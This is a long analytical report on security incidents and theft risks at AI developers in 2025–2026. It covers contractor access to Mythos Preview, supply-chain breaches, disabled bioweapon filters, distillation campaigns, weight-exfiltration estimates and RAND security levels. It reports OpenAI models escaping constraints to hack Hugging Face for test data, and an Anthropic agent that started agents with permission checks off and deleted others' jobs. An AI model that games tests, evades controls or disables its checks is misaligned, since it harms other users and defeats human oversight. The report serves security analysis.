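### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic probably reported the outcome of its investigation in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, its second regular assessment of the dangers from its own models. The company described an incident that closely resembles the Discord case but did not name the group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, give matching summaries.

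The contractors in that incident worked for data-labelling vendors, which pay people to rate a model's answers and write better ones. A few of them exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an *API key*, a code a program sends with each request to prove it has permission. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work.

| | Press accounts in April | Anthropic's account in August |
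|---|---|---|
| People involved | A Discord group, including one contractor's employee | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The employee's login and a guessed address | A platform flaw that gave them an API key |
| Models | Mythos Preview and reportedly others | Several, including Mythos Preview |
| Duration | From 7 April, and still going when Bloomberg reported | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two |
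| End | Not reported | Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it |

Bloomberg's report came exactly 14 days after the group first used Mythos, which fits Anthropic's statement that the contractors could reach the model for roughly two weeks. The contractors could reach other models before that, which would explain the claim about unreleased ones. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, which could have been Bloomberg's request for comment. If so, Bloomberg's source was right that the group still had access, but the group lost it around the time the story appeared.

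The two accounts of how the unauthorised users gained access are also compatible. A guessed address is useless without permission to send requests to it, and the API key could have provided that permission. It is more likely that the accounts describe one incident than two, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. Two incidents would mean that people used the same model without authorisation twice in the same month, through the same kind of vendor, and that Anthropic left the better-known incident out of its list.

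Anthropic says that nobody took model weights, reached customers' data or broke into its core networks. It can't have known how long the access would have lasted without the tip. The contractors could use Mythos for about two weeks before the company knew, and it then took 90 minutes to respond, so more than 99% of the exposure came before it knew. A response that took a whole day would have lengthened the exposure by only about 7%. The exposure would have been half as long if the company had noticed the access a week earlier.

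### The chain back to LiteLLM

The clues from Mercor had reached the Discord group through at least two earlier break-ins. The chain began with LiteLLM, a free software package that programs use to send requests to different companies' AI models, which makes it one of the AI gateways Google's researchers warned about.

According to Tom's Hardware, a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM. A different group, Lapsus$, then used the compromised package to get into Mercor, which it had picked as a target. When an attacker tampers with a popular package, organisations may let the attacker in through a routine install. The attacker or another group can then choose the most valuable of those organisations to target.

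Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including job candidates' profiles and other personal information. Mercor also handled data for AI developers. Several class-action lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

The stolen material included details of how Anthropic named and located its models. According to The Decoder, the information the Discord group used was publicly available by then, so the group did not need to know anyone in Lapsus$. The naming convention became useful once someone combined it with a contractor's login, though it would look trivial in a list of exposed data next to thousands of people's personal records.

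The Mercor breach probably helped the group find Mythos faster, but Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that it caused the breach at Anthropic. The group also needed a way into the vendors' system, which the Mercor data did not provide. The contractor may have known Anthropic's naming habits from work, in which case the group could have found Mythos without the stolen data.

The earlier links are less certain. Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, reports an allegation that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from another company, Delve. If these were certificates of good security practice, they could have hidden weaknesses from LiteLLM's customers, but TeamPCP would still have had to find a way in.

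Anthropic controlled which models it made available in a system that contractors could enter, though it could not have prevented the break-in at LiteLLM and may not have known that Mercor depended on the package. According to Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic told reporters in April that it worked with a small number of vendors, but the August report showed how many people even a few vendors could involve.

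### Eleven months without filters

About 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. During those eleven months, the filters Anthropic had deployed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on these platforms. Anthropic had mistakenly given many outsiders privileged model access, without anyone breaking in.

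A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have blocked, so the staff who review suspicious requests had nothing to review. The vendors vetted their own workers, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unskilled people seeking weapons. It said that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job, for example as a *red-teamer*, someone paid to test a model by trying to make it misbehave.

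Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had typed during the period, across around 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

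The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but much less so about red-teaming, which Anthropic had named as a likely route for a dangerous person. A red-teamer who asks for help with a weapon seems to be doing their job. If three of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were real attempts, there is about a 78% chance that a random sample of 30 would include none of them. Even if the sample included one, staff would have had to recognise that the request was sincere.

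Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated work over weeks, and that most of the conversations were short. This probably lowers the risk, but the average person had about 2,660 exchanges, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations.

The mistake also affected the Mythos incident. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, while it was running without its biological filters. Those filters were one of its main safeguards. Both problems ended in April 2026, so investigating one may have led Anthropic to the other.

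Anthropic had overlooked the feedback platforms when it assessed its risks in February. It later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and wrote that finding this gap made similar undiscovered problems seem more likely.

### Files and code left in public

In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed about 3,000 internal files. They included details of its Mythos model, which were in a database that anyone could open. Fortune reported the model's existence before Anthropic announced it. Then, on 31 March, the company published the 512,000 lines of code described earlier, which came from Claude Code, its programming tool.

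Neither exposure gave anyone access to Mythos, but both could have helped an intruder. People who collect information about unreleased models, as the Discord group did, learned in advance that a powerful one was coming. Source code can show how a program contacts the company's servers and what responses it expects. But no public evidence connects either exposure to the guess on 7 April, and the Mercor data is enough to explain it.

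A developer can take down a database or a package in minutes, but it can't recall copies already made or easily tell who has them. When files are open to everyone, a spy's download looks much like a journalist's or a search engine's.

### Intruders that were not people

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their constraints and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that the models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. DW quotes Hugging Face as saying an AI agent system carried out the intrusion "end to end". Models under evaluation, as well as people, can therefore try to steal evaluation data.

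An AI agent can also cause a security incident using access that its owner gave it. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these new agents deleted many computing jobs that other people were running.

Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs. It can't confirm this because it had not logged the employee's AI use and its automated monitoring did not cover the agents. According to ai.rud.is, the company found out about the agents because of the damage they did. If one had only copied files, it might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive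 machines.

### How the intruders got in

| Case | Way in | What they reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Vendor and insider | Use of the model, and probably others | An outside tip, if Anthropic's August account describes the same case |
| Mercor, before April 2026 | Vendor, through a compromised package | Allegedly four terabytes, including clues about Anthropic | Not established |
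| Anthropic's internal files, spring 2026 | Mistake | About 3,000 files, including details of Mythos | Fortune reported on them |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Mistake | 512,000 lines of source code | The code was public |
| Feedback platforms, 2025 to 2026 | Mistake | Models without biological filters | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Direct intrusion by AI models | Hugging Face's systems, in search of help with a test | Hugging Face announced it |
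| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | Mistake with an employee's agents | Other people's computing jobs | The jobs disappeared |

The categories overlap. The contractor in the Mythos case was an insider who misused legitimate access, but Anthropic did not employ this person or control the hiring. A developer that monitors only its own staff would miss someone like that. The flaw in the data collection platform was presumably also somebody's mistake.

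The clear break-ins from outside were at Mercor, which handled data for AI developers, and at Hugging Face. The table lists none at Anthropic or OpenAI, but this doesn't show that their main defences are holding. The Discord group showed its access to a journalist, and the agent at Anthropic destroyed other people's work. A state hacker inside a developer's network would try to avoid doing anything so visible, so the table probably overrepresents amateurs and accidents.

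The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things it had no obligation to reveal, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic openly left some things out. It had a Claude model review the draft, and the model objected that the company had redacted all of one incident that was especially informative about how its models behave. There may be good security reasons for such omissions, but they prevent outsiders from counting incidents accurately.

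### The record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This still seemed true a year later. Anthropic said the contractors in the April incident had not reached any weights. The Financial Times' December 2026 report, as Gupta and Daily Sabah summarise it, described defences too weak to stop state hackers but mentioned no theft.

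A theft becomes publicly confirmed only if the developer notices it and someone then discloses it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a 50% chance of noticing a theft, and that half of the thefts it notices become public. Each theft then has a 25% chance of appearing in the public record. The chance that none would appear is about 56% if there were two thefts and about 24% if there were five. An empty record is good evidence that no thefts occurred only if the developer is good at both detection and disclosure.

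AI developers may not disclose every breach. Microsoft kept quiet about the theft of its database of software flaws for more than four years. An AI developer would have similar reasons to stay silent. It would want to keep its customers' trust, and if a foreign state was responsible, its own government might ask it not to disclose the breach.

Victims can also take a long time to discover a theft. Trenchant took 30 months. If a theft of weights took as long to discover, the clean record as of December 2025 would rule out only thefts before mid-2023. GPT-4 was about three months old then, and developers have since built much better models.

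Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than a list of vulnerabilities because the files are very large, so a developer that monitors its outgoing traffic has a good chance of detecting the copying. The developer is unlikely to detect the theft later, when the thief is running the model on his own computers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies, at least, did not have the weights of the best American models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that such companies were copying US models through their outputs. A company that had the weights would have much less reason to collect millions of answers. But an intelligence agency could have stolen a model for its own use and not shared it with its country's companies.

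Anthropic's assurances are also weakest against the most capable thieves. The company says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who can combine several zero-days, and it believes no leading developer can yet do so. An attacker who can get past a company's defences can often get past its monitoring too. Anthropic needed a tip to discover that contractors were using Mythos for harmless tasks, and it can't count on a tip if a foreign intelligence service breaks in.

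## What does a thief gain from an account, a copy or the weights?

For a thief who wants to attack computers in the near future, the weights are the most useful thing to steal, because he can then run the model without the developer knowing. An account on a restricted model is nearly as useful, but only until the developer closes it. A thief can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them, but the copy will be weaker than the original. Stolen research methods help only an organisation that can train its own models.

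| What the thief has | What he can do with it | How long it lasts | What it costs him to use | Who can watch him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account on a restricted model | Whatever the model does for trusted customers | Two or three weeks in known cases | Little, since the real customer pays | The developer |
| Answers from ordinary accounts | Train a model that imitates some abilities | Permanently, though the original moves on | Fees for millions of answers, plus training | The developer, while he collects them |
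| The weights | Run the model and retrain it | Permanently, though its lead fades within about a year | Specialised chips | Probably nobody |
| Research methods | Build better models of his own | Weeks to years | A full training programme | Probably nobody |

### An account on a restricted model

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for how much more a restricted model will do than a public one. Daybreak, the company's restricted-access programme for security work, has two tiers. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, has filters that block many security requests, and the model is also trained to refuse some. Customers in the Blue tier use Sol without those filters. Customers in the Red tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less.

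OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced hacking help, such as combining exploits or getting around a login.

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue tier | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous Red model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red tier | 95.0% |

A thief seeking this kind of help would gain almost nothing from a Blue account, because the model refuses nearly everything even without the filters.

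Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber differ mostly in how often they refuse requests. The table above counts a request as completed if the model responded, even if the response would not have worked. In one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits. Sol did better in a harder test of the same skill, but its lead shrank when OpenAI let both models take twice as many steps. Sol also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Criminals can also get some help from public models, as the hackers who attacked Latin American financial institutions did.

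Even so, a Red account would be valuable. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, all of which could help an attacker gain more control of a machine. A thief could use the account to search for similar flaws and keep them secret.

A thief with a stolen account would have to work quickly. The contractors who gained access to Mythos had it for about two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Two or three weeks is long enough for a large search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. If a thief repeated them on a stolen account, the real customer would be billed, and the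 charges might reveal the theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation has legitimate uses. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. Anthropic objects to companies that do it in secret and against its terms.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers have reached it through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic to hide them. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

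In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fake accounts to get answers to over 16 million requests (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it had accused at least seven, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). They included the five in this table, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
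|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Several of them wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. A model can learn more from training on these steps than on the answer alone. To make Claude reveal its reasoning, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, then trained several of the company's Qwen models on the results.

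Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. Customers who thought they were using a Chinese model may therefore have sent that information to an American company.

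Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But the NSA, the FBI and CISA have also accused Chinese companies. Their September warning named six and said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

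The size of Alibaba's campaign is uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic told US senators in June that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The September count covers an overlapping period but has five times as many exchanges and refers to only about 3,500 accounts. Traffic may have surged in July, or Anthropic may have counted different parts of the campaign.

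The accused companies have said little. The three named in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, four of the companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose article Broadband Breakfast reprinted as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies by calling the claims groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies also use, according to a state media report, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, made a similar argument about the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). They are right that the technique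 is common, but this doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts.

### What answers can't transfer

A model trained only on another model's answers usually performs much worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

Distillation also probably can't replace the rest of a model's training, because it supplies too little text. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be 151 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained its older Qwen2 models on about 7 trillion. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the US agencies nevertheless call distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy. That could be true of the last stages of training, where the quality of the examples matters more than their volume.

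Buying a model's output would cost little compared with developing the same abilities independently. Output from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale, costs $50 per million tokens according to Exame, so 151 billion tokens would cost about $7.5 million. Alibaba mostly used Opus models, which are presumably cheaper, and the US agencies say Chinese developers saved money by sharing premium subscriptions.

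A distiller also can't copy answers that a model refuses to give. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too difficult to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. A stolen account on a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber would remove that obstacle for as long as the account worked, so a competitor might value it more than a criminal would.

Some of the campaigns did more than collect examples to copy. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which would let its own model learn by trial and error. A model trained this way could in principle become better than Claude at some tasks, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may have been too confident when he said that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us".

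### Why size protects the weights

The size of the weights slows down a thief. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, so the whole file is one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A thief who can leak 1 GB a day without attracting attention would need 1,000 days to copy it. If he could compress the file sixteen-fold, he would need about 63 days.

Brown and colleagues tested how much compression is realistic. Developers who compress models to run them more cheaply need the smaller version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. The researchers split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest match from a list of typical groups, and then retrained the model to repair the damage.

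Their best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced its weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15 and retrained the model on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they compressed the model about as much with a leading conventional method, it scored 23.5%, no better than guessing.

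The researchers call this sixteen-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to fourteen-fold. In the trillion-weight example, each weight starts at 8 bits, so the same method would shrink the file only about sevenfold, and the theft would take 144 days. To finish in 63 days, the thief would have to compress the weights to half a bit each. At 0.58 bits per weight, the small model's score had already dropped to 48.4%.

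A slow theft gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the chance of noticing is *p* each day, a thief who needs *T* days finishes undetected with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵀ

| Theft of the 1 TB model at 1 GB a day | Days | Chance of finishing if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of finishing if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 | 87% | 24% |
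| Half a bit per weight | 63 | 94% | 53% |

A developer with a 1% chance of noticing a theft each day would almost certainly stop the uncompressed theft, but would miss the 144-day one about a quarter of the time.

It isn't clear that large models compress as well as the small one did. Qwen2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, losing about half its advantage over guessing. The researchers had retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, which may explain part of the loss. They suspect bigger models are easier to compress, because the weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits. But they didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. A compressed model that passes an exam might still fail at a long hacking task.

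### How the weights might leave

In the study's scenario, the thief has already broken into the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to fake users. The number of days he needs is

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the amount of data that each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake users, and *s* is the share of the data in which he can hide something.

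Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, 200,000 fake users and stolen data hidden in a tenth of the output. If users receive only text, the formula predicts that stealing the weights would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one picture a day, it would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it. The pictures shorten the theft more than the compression does, and limits on outgoing data would slow it in either case.

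The assumption of 200,000 fake users favors the thief, since the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 accounts in total. With 20,000 fake users, the compressed theft would take about five years through text alone, or 37 days with pictures. The study also leaves out the risk that the developer notices the computation needed to compress the model on its servers.

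None of this applies to an insider who can reach the files in person. A portable drive can hold one terabyte, and Peter Williams used a portable drive to steal code from Trenchant.

The researchers also tried three ways to protect the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that stolen pieces would not fit together, worked less well than hoped because an attacker could undo part of it. The most promising defence was a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records the time and place of each copy. It survived further training, but the researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A developer would need to examine the stolen weights to find the watermark, so it wouldn't expose a spy agency that kept them to itself.

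### Running a stolen model

A thief also needs computers with enough memory. If each chip holds 80 GB, one copy of the 1 TB model needs at least 13 chips, plus memory for running it. Halving the precision of the weights, which developers often do to save money, would reduce that to seven. A well-funded gang could probably rent that many chips. Running thousands of copies at once would take far more, but a large state could supply them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve estimate that China has 14% of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States 74%.

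A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If the public version has the same underlying skill as the version reserved for trusted customers, the thief doesn't need the reserved one. OpenAI's mixed test results for Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest that the two are close in skill.

The longer a thief takes to copy a model, the less of the model's lead remains. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If a Chinese company began copying an American model on the day of its release and took 144 days, it would have only about two months before its own models caught up. If the copying took 63 days, it would have about five months. If it took 1,000 days, the company's own models would catch up long before the copying was finished.

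Seven months is an average, and a particular skill, such as writing exploits, might take longer to match. The model also doesn't get worse with age, so a criminal can still use it to attack a hospital running old software after better models come out.

### Methods that don't sit in one file

Research methods are less immediately useful to a thief than weights, but they are harder to guard. A developer can keep model weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, explains why this doesn't work for methods. A training recipe may exist as code, in a planning document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, so a thief can steal the code, copy the document or get an employee to talk. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short enough to overhear in a phone call.

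The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts, reviewed earlier cases and listed 44 ways to steal methods. Six of these were not in RAND's earlier study of model weights, including questioning staff under a pretext and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally give away secrets at conferences or parties. They thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, bad settings and former employees. The study reports judgements about what is feasible and doesn't measure how often such thefts happen.

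A thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved each new model they trained. A thief without the chips, data and skilled staff to use a method could still sell it to an organisation that has them.

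Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The Federal Reserve estimates that the United States has just over five times as much computing power as China. At the 2012–2023 rate, about 19 months of progress in methods would offset that gap. A single theft would close much less of that gap, because developers publish many of their methods and rivals discover others for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate what any particular theft would be worth, but they note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

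The thefts can also overlap. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, and a model's answers can show that a new technique exists.

The study's main recommendation is to divide methods into compartments, so that few people know all of them. It sets out five levels of protection, and the first two are mostly ordinary good practice. By the third, staff would notice the restrictions on their work. The fifth, meant to guard against the most determined states, could involve travel bans and living quarters on site. It would also prevent anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity.

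## How well protected are AI developers now?

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably keep most criminals from stealing their model weights, but probably not a determined state. Anthropic concedes this about itself, and the security assessments that the Financial Times described in December 2026 support the same conclusion. Outsiders know much less about how well either company protects its flaw reports and customer accounts, because those assessments used a scale that covers only weights.

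### How RAND built its scale

RAND (2024) drew up the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that developers and governments could discuss protection in the same terms. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 held senior posts at leading AI companies and four more had worked at such organisations. Only two specialised in insider threats, though the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

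The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. These include cracking passwords, bribing employees, tampering with a supplier's software and breaking into the building with weapons. The researchers usually listed a method only if they found a real attack that had used it, though they relaxed this rule for some attacks specific to AI. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

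The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, so the final scores reflect the researchers' sense of the central opinion. The researchers then generally placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. For example, if a method scored 1 for amateurs and opportunistic professionals, 2 for criminal syndicates and 5 for the strongest states, the defence against it would first appear at SL3.

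| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at random | Two-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
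| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get past all of them. If the layers fail independently, an attacker with a 50% chance at each gets through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. But if a state's hackers have a 90% chance at each layer, they still get through all eight 43% of the time. Developers therefore need stronger layers as well as more of them, and from SL4 upwards RAND doesn't trust software alone to protect the most critical points.

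The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed widely about the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought that limit was unnecessary or impractical.

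RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not as a standard that a company can formally pass or fail. One gap can also undermine strong security elsewhere. If a company meets SL4 everywhere except on one forgotten server that holds a spare copy of the weights and meets only SL2, a thief will target that copy. "Just below SL3" could therefore describe a company with a trivial omission or one with a serious vulnerability.

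### What the levels leave out

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* covers only weights, partly because they are easier to guard than other secrets. The files are huge, and most people who use a model don't need direct access to them. Vulnerability reports are harder to protect because they are short and have to be shared with outsiders.

A limit on outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights nearly hopeless but would hardly delay the theft of vulnerability reports. At 1 GB a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy a one-terabyte model, but could copy all 4,458 reports in Anthropic's November backlog in about an hour if each took up 10 kilobytes.

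The levels also don't cover the misuse of legitimate access to a model. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 used an API key, as The Next Web reported, and never accessed the weights. A company with excellent protection for its weights could still have suffered that incident. A good rating is still useful to customers, because many of the measures, such as checks on suppliers and strong logins, also protect other things. But customers would need separate evidence about who can read flaw reports and use restricted models.

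The scale is also becoming outdated. RAND expected attackers at SL3 to have some zero-days and leading states to have large numbers of them, which is one reason SL4 calls for four layers. Since then, AI models have made zero-days much easier to find. A criminal gang with a few weeks' access to a model like Mythos could build a supply that only a state would have had in 2024, and SL3 defences might not stop the gang. A stolen list of flaws could help attackers in the same way if the developer used some of the affected software.

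### The ratings of December 2026

The Financial Times published its story on 4 December, two days after the NSA's warning about encryption. According to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, two people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times the ratings, which put both companies at or just below SL3. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not confirm the story. The published accounts give no ratings for Google, Meta or xAI.

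The most detailed criticism came from Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security closely. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping a state like China would take much more. According to Gupta, she said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow research.

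Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The acknowledgments in RAND's report list her among the contributing experts, so she was judging the companies by a framework she had helped inform.

Security experts attribute the weak protection to the cost of security, the risk of falling behind competitors, and how little the government has done to help, according to a Taiwanese account of the story, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Rosen, who now directs research at a think tank on AI policy, wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and its expertise with the companies.

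Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Gupta's account doesn't include this objection, only a statement that Anthropic had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to cooperate on the problem.

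The objection is partly reasonable. Someone outside the company can't see whether an alarm works or whether a forgotten copy of the weights exists, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may not mean much. But internal access could also have revealed problems that RAND missed, which would make the true level lower. The objection also doesn't rebut the main finding, that the company can't reliably keep out state hackers, because Anthropic had already said so in August.

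It is also unclear how much independent evidence supports the ratings, since the two unnamed people and Rosen may all have relied on the same assessments. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also places leading AI companies at roughly SL3. A rating for weight security can easily miss other kinds of theft. The article mentions a reported 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

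### What Anthropic says about its own defences

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and says it has applied them to the relevant models since May 2025. Unlike RAND's similarly named SL3, ASL-3 includes filters against weapons misuse as well as security measures.

SL3 is also supposed to stop disgruntled employees, whereas Anthropic's August risk report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of the company's protections. If "sophisticated" covers an engineer with wide access and a grudge, Anthropic's target is lower than SL3, which would fit Rosen's description. If it means only trained spies, the two standards are close.

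According to the blog ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls on the weights. Some match measures in RAND's SL2 and SL3, including hardware security keys, two-person approval for access to the weights, and monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems and allows computers to run only approved programs. These two controls resemble SL4 measures, but RAND requires the data limit to be built into hardware, and it is unclear from the blog's summary whether Anthropic's is.

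Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but removed the caveats from the public version and did not identify the six controls. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two-person approval rule, for instance, has exceptions. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief choose which controls to attack first.

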